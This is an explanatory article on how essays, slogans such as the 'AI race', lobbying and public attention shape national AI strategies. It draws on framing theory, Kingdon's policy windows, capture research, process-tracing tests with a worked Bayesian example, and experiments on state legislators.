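# How essays, framings and slogans enter national AI strategies

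## What a framing is and which government documents it can enter

A national AI strategy is a government document that sets out a country's aims for artificial intelligence, usually without legal force of its own. Governments have published such papers since 2016, when the Obama administration released three reports on AI in its last months in office. China, France and Germany followed within about two years. Much of the vocabulary in these papers began outside government, in essays, books, open letters, company submissions and speeches. The three main accounts of how it got in are that persuasive writers changed officials' minds, that companies with something to gain planted the words, and that officials had already decided what to do and picked up whatever language would justify it. Each account may be true of some documents, or of some sentences in one document. The first step in judging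 which account fits is to look at the words themselves and the kind of text they ended up in.

### Slogan, framing and argument

A framing is a way of describing an issue that defines the problem and so shapes which remedies look sensible. In a widely used definition, the communication scholar Robert Entman described framing as selection and salience (*Framing*, 1993). A speaker picks out some parts of a situation and makes them more noticeable, which promotes a view of what the problem is, what caused it, who deserves blame and what to do about it. Entman's example was the "cold war" frame in American news. Journalists who used it treated a foreign civil war as a problem, traced it to communist rebels, condemned the rebels as atheist aggressors and favoured American support for the other side.

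How a choice is described can change what people decide, even when the facts stay the same. Entman cited an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. One programme had a certain outcome and the other was a gamble. 72 percent chose the certain outcome when it was described as saving 200 people, but only 22 percent did when it was described as 400 people dying. The participants answered a single question with nothing at stake, whereas a ministry drafts a strategy over months, and Entman warned that a frame's presence in a text does not guarantee that it influences readers.

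A slogan is a short fixed phrase that expresses a framing and that people can repeat without giving the argument for it. Entman, drawing on the sociologist William Gamson, used the example of "affirmative action" to argue that once such a term is widely accepted, a speaker who uses a different one risks losing credibility or even the audience. An argument has premises and a conclusion, and a reader can check each premise separately.

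The "AI race" exists in all these forms. The slogan "Winning the Race" is on the cover of the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025).

The race framing describes AI development as a contest between countries, above all the United States and China, that one of them will win. In this framing, the problem is falling behind, the causes are the rival's effort and anything that slows developers at home, and the remedy is to build faster. On its *AI Action Plan* web page, the White House described what the winner would gain: "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the global standards".

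As an argument against regulation, the same idea needs at least four premises: China is pursuing the same goal, whoever gets there first keeps a lasting advantage, regulation slows American companies enough to change the result, and losing would do more harm than the regulation would prevent. If all four hold, the United States should regulate lightly. Senator Ted Cruz made a shorter version of this argument when he announced a hearing in 2025, saying that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations" (quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, 2025). He stated the premise about regulation and took the others as given, although critics quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) hold that the race with China began as a fiction.

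People can repeat the slogan without having examined the argument behind it. Two officials can both talk of an AI race while one wants limits on chip sales to China and the other wants fewer rules for companies at home. The slogan's appearance in a government text is therefore weak evidence that a particular argument came with it.

People also disagree about how to frame AI. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) drew on 57 interviews with AI professionals and about 1.8 million newspaper articles and social media posts, and found that whether to slow AI down or speed it up was one of three main debates over how to see the technology. Framing AI as a race assumes that speeding up is right, because slowing down would mean losing. Anthis and colleagues also note that people in a young field have few settled framings and borrow from older ones. The race framing has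 obvious precedents in the arms race and the space race.

### The documents and their legal force

National AI strategies have no standard form. *Talking AI into Being* (Bareis and Katzenbach, 2021) compares those of China, the United States, France and Germany, and the documents it treats as strategies include the proceedings of a White House summit, a plan from China's State Council and a report by French experts. A strategy of this kind gives nobody a right to sue if the government ignores it. Ministers can revise or drop it, and a new government often does.

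An advisory commission's report commits a government to even less, because the commission can only recommend. The government can drop much of what the report proposes, as happened in France. In September 2017 the prime minister, Édouard Philippe, asked Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament, to write a report on AI. According to HIIG's *Global AI race* (2018), an analysis from a Berlin research institute on internet and society, Villani's team heard 400 experts and held a public consultation with 1,639 participants. The team proposed four priority sectors. When President Emmanuel Macron presented the French strategy in March 2018, he took up two of them, health and transport, and left out a proposed public laboratory on how AI would change work. HIIG called the gap between the report's proposals and the government's commitments "striking".

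An executive order is a written instruction from the US president that binds federal agencies within existing law. Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14179 on 23 January 2025, three days after returning to office. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), opens by invoking the authority that the Constitution and the laws give the president. That authority lets a president direct officials but not write new law for companies. ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, accordingly lists the order as applying mainly to government and not to the private sector.

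Executive orders are also easy to undo. According to the notes in Counsel Stack's copy of the US Code, President Trump revoked President Biden's October 2023 order on safe and trustworthy AI on 20 January 2025, and Biden's order on AI infrastructure, signed in his last week in office, lasted about six months.

A statute is a law that a legislature enacts. It can authorise spending and bind companies and citizens as well as agencies. It stays in force until the legislature changes it or a court strikes it down. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, for example, has remained in effect through two changes of president.

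### Four steps of commitment

Sentences in the same document can differ in how much they commit a government to. Executive Order 14179, as reproduced by the Benton Institute, makes it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global artificial intelligence (AI) dominance", which is an aim that no official could breach. The next sentence gives named officials 180 days to produce an action plan for AI. It therefore makes more sense to grade each sentence than the whole document, and a four-step scale covers the range.

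| Step | What the government has done | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase | Used the words in a title, preamble or statement of aims | "Dominance" as the aim of Executive Order 14179 |
| Recommendation | Published a proposal on which somebody still has to act | The Villani report's laboratory on the future of work |
| Instruction | Told particular agencies or officials to do something, often by a date | The 180-day deadline for an AI action plan |
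| Money or legal duty | Provided funds, or made a rule that courts can enforce | The $2.1 billion AI research park that China had begun to build in Beijing by late 2018 |

Macron said in 2018 that France would spend €1.5 billion on AI during his term, but a figure in a speech is only a promise until a budget provides the money. The steps measure how far a government has bound itself, not how much effect the words have, since investors may respond to a phrase and agencies may ignore an instruction. A phrase can also spread to new documents without moving up a step. "Dominance" went from the January order into the opening sentence of *America's AI Action Plan* in July, and in both places it was a statement of aims.

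### Channels

A channel is the route by which an idea reaches the people who draft a government text. The main ones are:

- A commission: the government appoints people to study a question, and their report supplies wording as well as proposals.
- A staff appointment: somebody who already holds the view takes a job that involves drafting.
- A consultation: officials invite written comments and can borrow from the answers.
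- Lobbying: companies or campaign groups press their case with officials and legislators, often through paid specialists.
- Direct access to a leader: an executive, investor or writer talks to a president or minister without going through the staff.
- Borrowing from abroad: drafters take over a phrase or proposal from another government.

Consultations often produce a public file of submissions that anyone can compare with the final text, but a conversation over dinner may leave only the later recollections of the people at the table, who may have reasons to exaggerate.

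### Kingdon's windows

Officials may ignore a proposal for years and then put it into an order within weeks. The best-known explanation for this timing comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon's 1984 study of federal policymaking. Kingdon described three "streams" that run more or less separately. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as something government should fix, often after a crisis. In the policy stream, specialists circulate, criticise and revise proposals. In the politics stream, elections, new administrations, public mood and pressure groups change what leaders want. Major change becomes possible when all three streams meet, in a short "policy window" before attention moves elsewhere.

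Solutions therefore usually come before problems. Cairney (2018), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, treats this as central to the theory because once policymakers turn to an issue, it is too late to develop a proposal from scratch. This creates an opening for the policy entrepreneur, a person inside or outside government who invests time and reputation in an idea and waits for a problem to attach it to. Kingdon wrote that "advocates lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand", and compared them to surfers waiting for a big wave.

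Cairney's distinction between uncertainty and ambiguity helps explain why framing matters. Uncertainty is a lack of knowledge, which evidence can reduce. Ambiguity means that there is more than one reasonable way to describe a problem, and evidence alone cannot settle which to use. AI is ambiguous in this sense because it can reasonably be described as mainly a matter of national rivalry, jobs or safety. Once policymakers settle on a description, they ask for evidence and proposals that fit it. If Kingdon and Cairney are right, an essay or company submission is most likely to succeed when it describes the problem in terms that officials already partly accept and includes a measure ready for them to sign.

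Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh have applied the model to AI in two papers. *Why and how is the power of Big Tech increasing* (2025) treats the launch of ChatGPT as a focusing event, meaning a sudden event that draws attention to an issue. *The rise of Big Tech as super policy entrepreneurs* (2026) argues that the largest technology companies now work in every stream at once. They draw attention to some problems over others, offer their own products as solutions, and lobby. This is a plausible account of how companies could plant wording in government documents. However, the paper's picture of these companies is an "ideal type", a deliberately pure description, and Taeihagh accepts in an article for the National University of Singapore that public backlash can still stop them from getting what they want.

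*From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) reports a 2024 study by Schiff of social media and the US Congress. Legislators' attention to AI followed the public's only when the public was discussing economics. It did not follow public discussion of ethics, even though legislators' own interest in AI ethics was growing. This finding fits better with the idea that governments listen to what suits them.

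Kingdon's model has well-known weaknesses. It explains how issues get onto the agenda, but many go no further. Signé describes later versions that divide the process into an agenda window, which may yield only a broad commitment, and a decision window, in which vetoes and party numbers matter. That division matches the difference between a phrase and a legal duty fairly well. The model is also based on Washington, where no one person can do much to influence the three streams. In smaller governments, Cairney notes, a single entrepreneur may influence all three. Its metaphor is loose enough that an analyst who looks for a window only after a policy has passed will nearly always find one. Cairney cites a count of 311 published applications of the model between 2000 and 2014 and complains that most scholars use it superficially.

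### What the language of strategies does

Bareis and Katzenbach argue that the prose in a strategy has effects even though much of it never becomes more than words. They read fourteen documents from the four countries and called strategies a "hybrid of policy and discourse" because they both describe a future and direct money towards it. Their main concept is the sociotechnical imaginary, a shared vision of a desirable future built around a technology, which the state can back with rules and funds.

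Bareis and Katzenbach found much the same story everywhere. In it, AI is a revolution that will arrive whatever anyone does, and countries must adopt it because others are competing. The German high-tech strategy, for example, warned that "the fast beat the slow". The outcome holds both promise and danger, so a national leader must step in. They point out that this story is not quite consistent, since an inevitable development leaves a leader little to decide. The inconsistency is still politically convenient, because inevitability settles the question of whether to go ahead while uncertainty about the outcome gives the leader something to do. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) argues that treating AI as inevitable also narrows the range of policies people consider workable.

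The futures differed a good deal. German officials wrote about manufacturing and ethical principles, Macron about a humanist renaissance, the first Trump administration about free markets and the American worker, and the Chinese government about public services and social stability. Bareis and Katzenbach argue that once a government funds its version, it starts to bring that future about and comes under pressure to deliver it, a process they call lock-in. Their close reading establishes that visions and spending appear side by side, but a finance ministry could have agreed the sum before speechwriters wrote the vision.

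*Great power competition for global leadership in artificial intelligence (AI)* (Landwehr-Matlé, Oppermann and Lambach, 2026) is a larger study, covering 81 official documents that the United States, China and the European Union published between 2016 and mid-2023. It analyses each power's documents as a story with a setting, protagonists and a plot. In the American story, the United States is a leader under challenge that has to win the race, or at least not lose it, and China is its main rival. The Chinese story is also competitive, but its plot is national development, with China becoming a global AI superpower by 2030, and the publicly available documents discuss economic and social transformation more than military uses. In the European story, the EU accepts being one leader among several and hopes to gain influence through trustworthy AI.

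This complicates the charge that the race is a Western invention. Chinese officials do write about catching up with the United States and overtaking it, though they don't focus on winning a race. Landwehr-Matlé and colleagues suspect that status is part of the motive for all three powers, as it was with earlier prestige technologies. They also conclude that such narratives justify investments and inform policy choices. This is plausible, but they studied how governments describe AI competition and left policies and capabilities aside, so they did not test it against what the three powers later spent or enacted.

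## What influence means and what would prove it

An essay, slogan or lobbying campaign has influence if the government's document or policy would have been different without it. It can change one without the other. For example, if a speechwriter takes the phrase "the AI race" from an essay after the minister has settled the budget and the rules, the essay has changed only the document. Shared wording is easy to find with a search engine, but most people who ask about influence want to know whether the government would have acted differently.

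### Persuasion, capture and justification

There are three accounts of how outside language gets into government texts. In persuasion, the argument changed officials' minds. In capture, an interested party got its own text inserted, and the resulting policy serves that party at the public's expense. In justification, officials had already decided and used the language to support their decision. Each account predicts something different about timing, wording and who gains.

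| Account | Timing | Wording | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Officials change their position after they meet the argument | The reasoning carries over, often in the officials' own words | Possibly nobody in particular, and the officials' usual allies may lose |
| Capture | The text changes after the company submits or lobbies | Exact wording carries over where it has legal or financial effect, as in definitions and exemptions | The party that supplied the wording |
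| Justification | Officials settle on the policy before they start using the words | The slogan carries over without its premises, mostly into titles and preambles | The officials and whoever already backed the policy |

Timing is the best guide to whether a government used an essay to justify a plan it already had. If a ministry asked for money for a computing centre a year before anybody there had read the essay that supposedly inspired it, the essay did not make the ministry want the centre. It could still have helped the ministry get the money by giving it a justification that persuaded a sceptical treasury.

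Officials who are persuaded by an argument should also apply it where it is inconvenient. An official who believes that winning an AI race matters more to the country than almost anything else should support measures that domestic companies dislike as well as ones they like. One who mentions the race only when opposing regulation may just be looking for a justification.

Who gains from a policy is the weakest guide to who influenced it, because nearly every AI policy benefits some company, which may never have asked for it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's point that a rule can match one group's preferences without that group having captured anything. The definition of capture he wrote with David Moss, quoted in New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, therefore requires that regulation move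 away from the public interest and towards the industry's "by the intent and action of the industry itself".

That definition also requires a view of what the public interest is. Engstrom (2013) points out that arguments about capture therefore depend on knowing what policy would have looked like if it had served the public, which is difficult to establish. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that the laws a legislature has passed could stand in for the public interest. Capture would then mean policy that follows industry's wishes instead of the statute's purpose. This works better for an agency that applies an old law than for a national AI strategy, which governments often write before there is much law to compare it with.

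"Capture" is also an easy accusation to make. *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, a study of rulemaking at the US Food and Drug Administration, found that interest groups were more likely to call a rule captured when they had not got their way. People on both sides of the AI debate use the term. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites the danger of capture as a reason for caution about new AI regulation, because officials who know little about the technology will turn to the dominant companies for advice. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also opposes a central regulator, but holds that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors, and treats lawyers, doctors, media companies and others whose incomes AI threatens as an equal concern.

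### Research on AI companies and capture

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues asked people close to US policymaking how companies try to shape it. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, with a congressional staffer, a former staffer, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Four of the interviews were with experts from the EU and the UK. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a company developing general-purpose AI models. The lead author showed interviewees a list of possible mechanisms and asked which mattered most in AI policy.

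Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, and advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, came up in 13. Ten interviews covered industry's hold over academic research, and nine covered its control over the information governments receive. Influence through the media came up in seven, as did influence through the high status of technology executives.

Agenda-setting is the mechanism closest to framing. Interviewees told Wei and colleagues that companies regularly warned policymakers against regulation, arguing that the United States had to win an "AI arms race" with China. Companies also presented safety and innovation as opposites and moved discussions onto technical details, where they knew more than the other participants. They offered their own voluntary safety policies as a model for the law. An executive at a European think tank thought the period before a law is drafted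 might matter most, because it determines what the draft looks like.

In the economist George Stigler's classic 1971 account of regulatory capture, established companies want strict rules because rules keep out new competitors. Most interviewees instead feared that companies would get weak regulation or none. Only three discussed using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted that it applied. One of those two thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a single training run could cost a billion dollars.

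A former congressional staffer said in the interviews that companies can support people whose sincere beliefs already suit the companies, "rather than paying them to change their view". This makes persuasion and capture harder to separate. An official who reads such a person's essay may be honestly persuaded by someone who believes what they wrote, and the company's money will have affected only which sincere author the official read.

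Most of the experts did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI had been captured, and Wei and colleagues warn against concluding that it had. The interviewees could not easily have agreed on a test for capture, because they named 14 different goals for AI regulation, and only preventing harm came up in more than seven interviews. The counts show how many experts considered a mechanism important, not how much it changed policy. The sample was small and not random, the list of mechanisms may have prompted some answers, and the interviews took place a year before the second Trump administration began.

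Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (2026), are less cautious and call capture an emergency. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances in 100 news articles, 75 of which came from Reuters. Nearly half the articles also contained a narrative defending such conduct. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation, in 16 percent of articles, followed by complaints about red tape, in 15 percent. The group of narratives about the national interest, which includes the "AI race", was also among the most frequent.

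One mechanism on the list is "government adopting industry framing", which covers officials who repeat industry's positions while playing down others. A minister who reached the same view independently could look identical in a news story, so counting the shared framing as capture assumes what needs to be proved. Birhane and colleagues say that their study is descriptive and cannot show effects on regulation. The coding also took a lot of judgement. Two people read each article separately, and before discussing their differences they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35.

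Tran and colleagues studied public comments, which leave better records. They collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information about AI, and extracted the evidence each one cited. Businesses cited less evidence than other commenters did in comments of the same length, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and more law. The result gives little support to the idea that companies capture AI policy by flooding the public comment process with technical information. It doesn't rule out other kinds of influence, since the study measured what people submitted rather than what agencies adopted, and companies that can meet with officials may not need to cite evidence in their comments.

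An earlier study by Love, which Tran and colleagues describe, comes closer to measuring effects. It examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that when agencies cited a public comment, they left the binding text unchanged about two-thirds of the time. Agencies often cited comments that they went on to reject. In Love's view, they acknowledge comments to build a record they can defend in court while keeping to their own plans. This is close to justification, so even a footnote in a government document is poor evidence of influence. Other researchers have found that agencies do respond to the content of comments, and that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules.

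### Five kinds of evidence

Evidence of influence can be an earlier date, matching text, documented access, testimony from drafters, or a comparison with what would have happened otherwise.

To influence a strategy, an essay must reach the drafters before they write the passage it supposedly inspired. Publication dates are only a rough guide, because authors send drafts to friends in government and ministries finish documents months before releasing them. Even when the order is certain, it proves little, because thousands of articles about AI come before any given strategy and nearly all of them have no influence on it.

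Matching text is stronger evidence of influence the less likely it is to arise by chance. A shared call for "global leadership in AI" is almost no evidence, but an unusual list of categories in the same order, or the same arithmetical mistake, is much less likely to be a coincidence. Even then, a match doesn't show who copied whom, or whether both documents copied a third. A missing citation is no evidence against copying if the government has reserved the right to reuse text without attribution, as the US government did when it invited comments on its 2025 action plan. Comparing texts also tends to miss persuasion, because an official who has absorbed an argument may express it entirely in their own words.

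Calendars, visitor logs, lobbying registers and released emails, such as the records that came out of the US National Security Commission on AI, can show that somebody had access to officials and therefore an opportunity to influence them. Wei and colleagues report that 77 percent of the registered meetings on AI that senior members of the European Commission held in 2023 were with industry. This indicates who gets a hearing, but not which sentences changed afterwards. Officials may also choose to meet people who already agree with them, in which case the access results from their views rather than causing them.

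Drafters can say what they read, what they had planned to write and who made them change it. No other source is as close to the decision, but drafters forget, and they have reputations to protect. An official may prefer to credit a philosopher over a lobbyist, or personal judgement over both. Testimony is most useful when it could harm the witness's reputation, as when an official admits to pasting in a company's paragraph. It also helps if the witness gave the account before the document became famous or controversial.

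The last kind of evidence is a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. It bears directly on the definition of influence but is usually the hardest to get. One good comparison is between drafts from the week before and the week after a meeting. A strategy can also be compared with that of a second ministry that had the same problem but never met the author, or with the previous government's plans. But ministries and governments differ in many ways, so the author may not be the reason their documents differ.

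Researchers who study lobbying often use a method that takes less work, which is to compare the outcome with what a group wanted. Dür (2008) calls this preference attainment and lists it beside process tracing and "attributed influence", which means asking people who they think had influence. Preference attainment can mislead because groups sometimes get what they want without doing anything. *Structural lobbying power?* (2026) addresses this problem with a survey of interest group leaders in eight European political systems during the Covid-19 pandemic. The sample included organisations that lobbied little or not at all, so the survey could show how far groups believe they get their way without trying.

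### Common cause, reverse flow and claims of credit

Three rival explanations can account for an essay and a strategy that look alike.

The writer and the officials may have used the same words because they responded to a common cause. The launch of ChatGPT in late 2022 prompted many people to write about AI at once, and the arms race and the space race had already given them a shared vocabulary. If there was a common cause, the same words should also appear in a third text that both sides had read, or in documents by officials who had no contact with the writer.

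The words may instead have passed from government to outside writers. Lobbyists have reason to use the language of the officials they are writing to, and officials can spread their own wording when they brief journalists and commission work from think tanks. A company that wrote to the White House about AI "dominance" in February 2025 could have taken the word from President Trump's January order. If the words did start in government, their earliest use should be in a speech, an order or an internal government paper.

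The third possibility is that the story of influence comes from people claiming credit. Think tanks need donors and lobbyists need clients, so both benefit when people believe they have changed policy. The claim can be sincere, because an author who finds a favourite phrase in a national strategy has no way of knowing about the other memos that contained it. The only evidence will then be the author's own account. Companies that don't want to be seen as having written a rule have the opposite incentive, so their silence doesn't prove that they had no part in it.

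### Process-tracing tests

Process tracing means testing a causal claim about one case by checking each step it predicts against documents and testimony. If the claim is that an essay influenced a national AI strategy, the steps might be that a particular drafter read the essay, the drafter put its idea into a draft, the drafter defended the passage against colleagues, and the passage stayed in the final text. A claim with evidence for only the first and last steps is weak.

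*Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) sorts evidence into four tests, based on whether passing is necessary for accepting a claim, sufficient, both or neither.

| Test | If the claim passes | If the claim fails | Example for an essay and a strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | Slightly more likely | Slightly less likely | Both texts use a common phrase |
| Hoop | Still possible | Eliminated | The essay reached the drafters before they wrote the passage |
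| Smoking gun | Confirmed | Somewhat less likely | The strategy repeats a distinctive list found in no other source |
| Doubly decisive | Confirmed, and its rivals eliminated | Eliminated | A complete set of drafts and emails shows where the passage came from |

A single test rarely settles a question of cause, and researchers more often combine several weaker ones. Collier illustrates this with "Silver Blaze", a Sherlock Holmes story about the death of a racehorse trainer. Hoop tests eliminate two suspects, and a handful of minor clues then point to the horse. An investigator of AI policy can work the same way. If no government paper used a phrase before the essay came out, the essay is unlikely to have taken it from government. If a thorough search also finds no older source, it is less likely that both took the phrase from one. The matching text is then stronger evidence of the essay's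 influence than it was at the start.

The strength of a clue depends on background knowledge. The dead trainer's unusual surgical knife proves that he meant to harm the horse only if such knives are so rare that he could hardly have had it for another reason. Similarly, a list of risk categories is a smoking gun only if it isn't standard in the field, and a political scientist who has never read an AI safety paper may not know whether it is.

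Elimination also has limits because rival explanations do not always exclude one another, a criticism by Sherry Zaks that Collier accepts in a 2019 addendum. A company's paper could have persuaded one official, given a second a justification and given a third the wording of an exemption to copy. Proof that one office used the paper as justification therefore does not rule out capture in another.

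### A worked example with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is a formula for updating a probability with new evidence. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, treat a probability as a rational degree of belief given limited information, so they can apply the rule to an event that happened only once.

Suppose a think tank publishes an essay on AI, and seven months later a ministry publishes a national strategy. An investigator wants to know whether the essay influenced the strategy's text and, before comparing the two, puts the probability at 20 percent. That figure would be too high for an essay picked at random, because most essays influence no strategy.

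The investigator then notices that both documents use the same common phrase. Ministries often write this way, so the chance of finding the phrase is 30 percent if the essay had no influence and 60 percent if it did. The probability that the essay had influence and the phrase appeared is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, and the probability that it had no influence and the phrase appeared is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. By Bayes' rule, the probability of influence rises from 20 percent to 0.12 ÷ (0.12 + 0.24), or 33 percent, so the essay probably still had no influence.

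Now suppose the investigator had instead found the essay's distinctive list of six categories, in the same order. The chance of finding it is again 60 percent if there was influence, but only 2 percent if there was not. The probability of influence becomes 0.12 ÷ (0.12 + 0.016), or 88 percent. The result differs from the earlier one only because the list is less likely to turn up without influence. This is why BetterEvaluation's *Process Tracing*, a guide for people who evaluate public programmes, rates uncommon smoking-gun evidence above the common kind.

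If the investigator looks for the list and doesn't find it, the probability of influence falls from 20 to about 9 percent. Failing a smoking-gun test should weaken a hypothesis without ruling it out, and here the ministry could have learned from the essay without copying its list.

The starting figure matters too, and two reasonable people may choose different ones.

| Starting probability | After the common phrase | After the distinctive list |
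|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 61% |
| 20% | 33% | 88% |
| 50% | 67% | 97% |

Someone who starts out thinking the chance of influence is 5 percent and someone who starts at 50 percent will still disagree strongly after seeing the common phrase. But after seeing the distinctive list, both will think influence is more likely than not.

The 2 percent figure is the weak point because it has to cover every way the list could have reached the ministry without the essay. Suppose the investigator learns that the list comes from an older technical standard that everyone in the field uses. The chance of finding it in the strategy without any influence from the essay might then be 40 percent, and the probability of influence would drop from 88 to 27 percent. It would drop by a similar amount if the investigator discovered that the ministry had shown the think tank an early draft.

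Searching more essays for matches also makes a coincidental match more likely. If an investigator compares the strategy with 100 essays that had no influence on it, and each has an independent 2 percent chance of a striking match, the chance of at least one such match is 87 percent. Reporting that match without mentioning the other 99 essays makes the evidence look far stronger than it is. If the common phrase and the distinctive list come from the same paragraph, they also can't be counted as two separate pieces of evidence, because a drafter who copied one would probably have copied the other.

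Nobody has measured figures like these for real strategies, so a probability of 88 percent for an actual document would look more exact than the evidence allows. The arithmetic can still help show where two people disagree. One may think the essay probably never reached the ministry, while the other thinks the wording is too odd to be a coincidence, and they would need different documents to settle each point.

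Even a certain match between the essay and the strategy would be evidence only about the strategy's text. To show that the essay changed the policy, an investigator would need to know what the ministry had planned beforehand. The investigator would also need to know when it made those plans, to tell whether the essay persuaded the ministry or was used to justify a decision it had already made. An account of how a phrase entered an AI strategy should therefore end by stating which of the five kinds of evidence support it, and whether that evidence concerns the government's words or its actions.

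## Experiments on how lawmakers respond to stories about AI

A government writes each national strategy only once, so nobody can compare it with a version written without a particular essay or slogan. Researchers can make that kind of comparison with lawmakers by sending a message to a random selection of them and comparing them with the rest. Because the selection is random, the groups should be alike on average apart from the message. Most of the experiments below took place in US state legislatures, which together have thousands of members. State legislators do not write national strategies, so the results apply to those documents only if the people who draft them respond in a similar way.

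### Six emails about AI

In late 2021, a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Purdue University political scientists Schiff and Schiff tested whether stories about AI attract lawmakers' attention as effectively as facts do. Working with a non-partisan AI think tank, they emailed the offices of about 7,300 state legislators. Each office received one of six emails, chosen at random.

Two of the six emails told a story, two gave expert information with a fact sheet, and two control emails only described the think tank and linked to its website. In each pair, one email was framed around economic and geopolitical competition and the other around ethics. The competition story was about growing competition between the United States and China. The ethics story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition.

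Schiff and Schiff measured whether anyone in the office clicked on the material, or signed up for or attended a webinar that December. They registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to select a flattering result afterwards. Their paper, *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (2023), reports that expert information raised engagement by 28 percent over the control emails and stories raised it by 34 percent. They concluded that stories worked as well as expert information, even on a subject as technical as AI.

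Both figures are relative to the control group and don't show how many offices responded. An increase of a third could mean that 40 offices per 100 responded instead of 30, or that 4 did instead of 3. The control emails also gave readers less to click on, so part of the increase may reflect curiosity about a story or fact sheet rather than greater interest in AI policy.

Legislators of both parties showed no detectable difference in engagement between the ethics emails and the competition emails. This counts against the idea that the race framing spread simply because lawmakers find it more interesting. Its place in national documents may owe more to who promotes it and whom those people can reach. However, state legislators have little responsibility for defence or foreign policy, so a White House official might respond more strongly to a story about China.

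Offices in well-staffed legislatures engaged more overall. So did offices in states that had not yet passed any AI laws, which suggests that outside groups get more attention before lawmakers have dealt with an issue. But the legislatures that most need information may have too few staff to read it.

A click does not show commitment, because an aide may open a link out of boredom or disagreement. Schiff and Schiff did not measure whether anyone changed their mind or sponsored a bill. A click falls below the first step on the four-step scale of commitment, which requires the office to use the words itself.

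Research on other subjects also suggests that stories attract attention. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* describes five randomised trials in which researchers emailed federal and state policymakers about substance use. The recipients had already championed the issue, so the trials could not show whether a story would interest someone indifferent to it.

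Lawmakers may also respond differently to AI now than they did in 2021. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2025) examines how partisan divisions enter AI policymaking, which at first appeared bipartisan. If Democrats and Republicans now associate particular phrases with their own side, the same six emails might no longer be equally effective with both parties. Surveys can record such changes but cannot easily show their causes. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), which draws on surveys from 2022 and 2023, identified only one earlier survey of US policymakers' opinions on AI.

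### Tweets by the public and Congress

Daniel Schiff's *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (2024), an observational study rather than an experiment, found that Congress followed the public's attention to AI on economics but not on ethics. Schiff collected about 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI and 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, all from 2017 to 2019, along with 5,773 *New York Times* articles. He used keyword lists to identify which tweets and articles discussed innovation, ethics or competition between countries. A tweet could count towards more than one framing.

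Tweets about AI from the public and from Congress can rise in the same weeks even if neither group influences the other, because any two series that rise over time will look related and a busy week often follows another busy week. Schiff's first method, a regression with ARIMA errors, allows for these patterns. It estimates how many more tweets Congress posted than its own past pattern would predict in weeks when public activity was one standard deviation (a measure of the typical distance from the average) above normal.

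| Subject | Usual congressional tweets per week | Extra tweets when the public was unusually active | Increase | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in general | 6.66 | 1.49 | 22.4% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | 2.28 | 0.46 | 20.2% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 1.98 | 0.26 | 13.1% | 0.149 |
| Competition | 0.81 | 0.03 | 3.7% | 0.733 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a link at least this strong if none existed. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05, and only the links for AI in general and for innovation meet that standard.

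In the other direction, unusually high activity in Congress went with only 2.4 percent more public tweets. Schiff treats this imbalance as a sign that influence ran mainly from the public to Congress. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because both counts come from the same week and so can't show which rose first. Congress's roughly seven tweets a week also naturally vary more in percentage terms than the public's 31,000. The p-values in the two directions are also almost identical, at 0.003 and 0.002.

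Schiff's second method, vector autoregression, does use the order of events. It predicts what the public, Congress and the newspaper will each do in a given week from what all three did in the previous two. The public is said to lead Congress if the public's earlier tweets improve the forecast for Congress beyond what Congress's own past can provide. Schiff found that public attention explained about 9 to 10 percent of the variation in congressional attention, with no comparable effect in reverse. The results for innovation and ethics followed the same pattern as before. The public can lead Congress in this sense without influencing it. If a company launched a new product, for example, AI enthusiasts might tweet about it days before a senator did, even if the senator never saw their tweets.

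Schiff offers two explanations for the result on ethics. Members of Congress may listen only to messages they already agree with, or the people tweeting about AI may have cared more about innovation, which came up in nearly four times as many of their tweets as ethics did. People who use the hashtag #AI are an unusual group, and many may be enthusiasts for the technology. Small numbers may also partly explain the result, since Congress posted only about two tweets a week on ethics. The estimated increase of 13 percent is too uncertain to rule out chance, but Schiff thinks the public may have had some influence that his data could not detect.

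Even so, the share of Congress's AI tweets that discussed ethics rose from almost none to about half over the three years. Among the public, it rose only from 5 or 6 percent to 8 percent. The share of Congress's AI tweets about competition rose from almost none to about a quarter. Neither change seems to have come from the public. On competition, Schiff suggests that members of Congress may have relied on military and foreign policy experts.

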